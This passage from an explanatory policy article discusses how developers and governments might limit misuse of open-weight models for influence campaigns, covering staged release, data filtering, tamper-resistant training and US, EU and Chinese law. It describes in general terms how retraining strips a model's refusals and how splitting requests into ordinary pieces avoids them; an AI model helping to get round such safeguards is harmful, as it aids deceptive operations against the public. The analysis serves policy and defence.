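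In a staged release, a developer first offers a model only through its own servers, watches how people misuse it, and then decides whether to publish the weights. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, partly because it feared that people would use the model for fake news and impersonation. It published a small version in February and the full model in November.

This works only if the developer looks for misuse and is willing to keep the weights private. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of releasing the model, which would leave little time to notice a campaign like the Iranian one. Operators could also wait until the weights came out before misusing the model.

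Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data so that the model can't easily reproduce it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested this by removing material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering didn't reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore with up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject, but the models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

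Filtering suits knowledge like this because relatively few documents contain it and a model rarely needs it for anything else. But a model learns to write political comments from almost everything people write, including forum posts, letters to the editor, novels and jokes, so a developer could not remove all of that text and still have a language model. Browser use is similarly hard to filter out, since an agent also has to read pages, fill in forms and click buttons to book a train ticket.

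A developer could remove manuals on running troll farms from the training data, but an operator could explain nearly everything in them in a paragraph of the prompt. Deception is the hardest part to filter. Suppose a real designer in Atlanta asks for help with a comment on immigration, and an Iranian operator asks for the same comment on behalf of an invented designer. The model uses the same skill for both, so no change to its training data could make it good at one and bad at the other.

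A developer can also use tamper-resistant training to try to make refusals harder to remove. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model to stop refusing, and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, found that small changes to how the attacker retrains the model could defeat two published methods of this type.

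Better methods may do more, and even an imperfect one could raise the price of removing a model's refusals above a few thousand dollars. That might deter a hobbyist, though probably not a state agency. Even a refusal that nobody can remove helps only with requests the model classifies as harmful, and an operator who asks for one ordinary comment at a time may never trigger it.

### What does the law say?

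The **United States** has no general ban on publishing open-weight models or using Chinese ones. In July 2024, under President Biden, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised against restricting open weights at that time and recommended monitoring for evidence of marginal risk. That advice is now largely outdated because it predates DeepSeek's R1 and Chinese models overtaking American ones in downloads. President Trump's 2025 AI plan encouraged American developers to publish open models.

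Most US proposals in 2026 have targeted Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says officials were considering limits on government purchases, security warnings and regulatory pressure on companies in July. The Commerce Department had already considered in 2025 whether to add several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to listed companies without a licence. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* said in July that the administration was almost certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list. According to Zhou, it had not added any in response to the distillation allegations by mid-October.

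A listing wouldn't necessarily keep Americans from downloading a model. The House chairmen note that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) is already on the list. Yet Nvidia offers a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face used the model to investigate a break-in.

Members of Congress have also tried to keep Chinese AI systems out of federal agencies, through a bipartisan bill that Newsday reported on in mid-2025. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would instead promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill moved forward about two weeks before the Times story.

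The House chairmen's November recommendations would go further and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also have companies list the AI models in their products. Congress or the agencies would still have to adopt them. Some may be sensible protection for a power company, but none would prevent an operator in Tehran from running DeepSeek.

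The **European Union** has more general rules. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers who publish models under a free and open-source licence from some paperwork, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has it. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

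The EU is also unusual in treating influence as a risk to assess in advance. The Act's voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation of large populations as one such risk, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The rules apply to Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU, so the European Commission could ask such a developer what it had done about fake accounts. It could also fine the developer, but a fine would not disable IntelEye's copy of the model.

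China hasn't decided how open its models should stay. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that China's 2023 regulation on generative AI similarly requires "equal emphasis on development and security". The regulation covers services offered to the public in mainland China, so it doesn't apply to an Israeli company that runs a downloaded model in Tel Aviv.

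*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that Chinese developers were still publishing weights in August, although analysts had warned that the rules might change. Lawfare reports that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could do more than any American law to keep the newest Chinese models from operators in Iran and Israel, though China's own state-backed operators would presumably keep their access.
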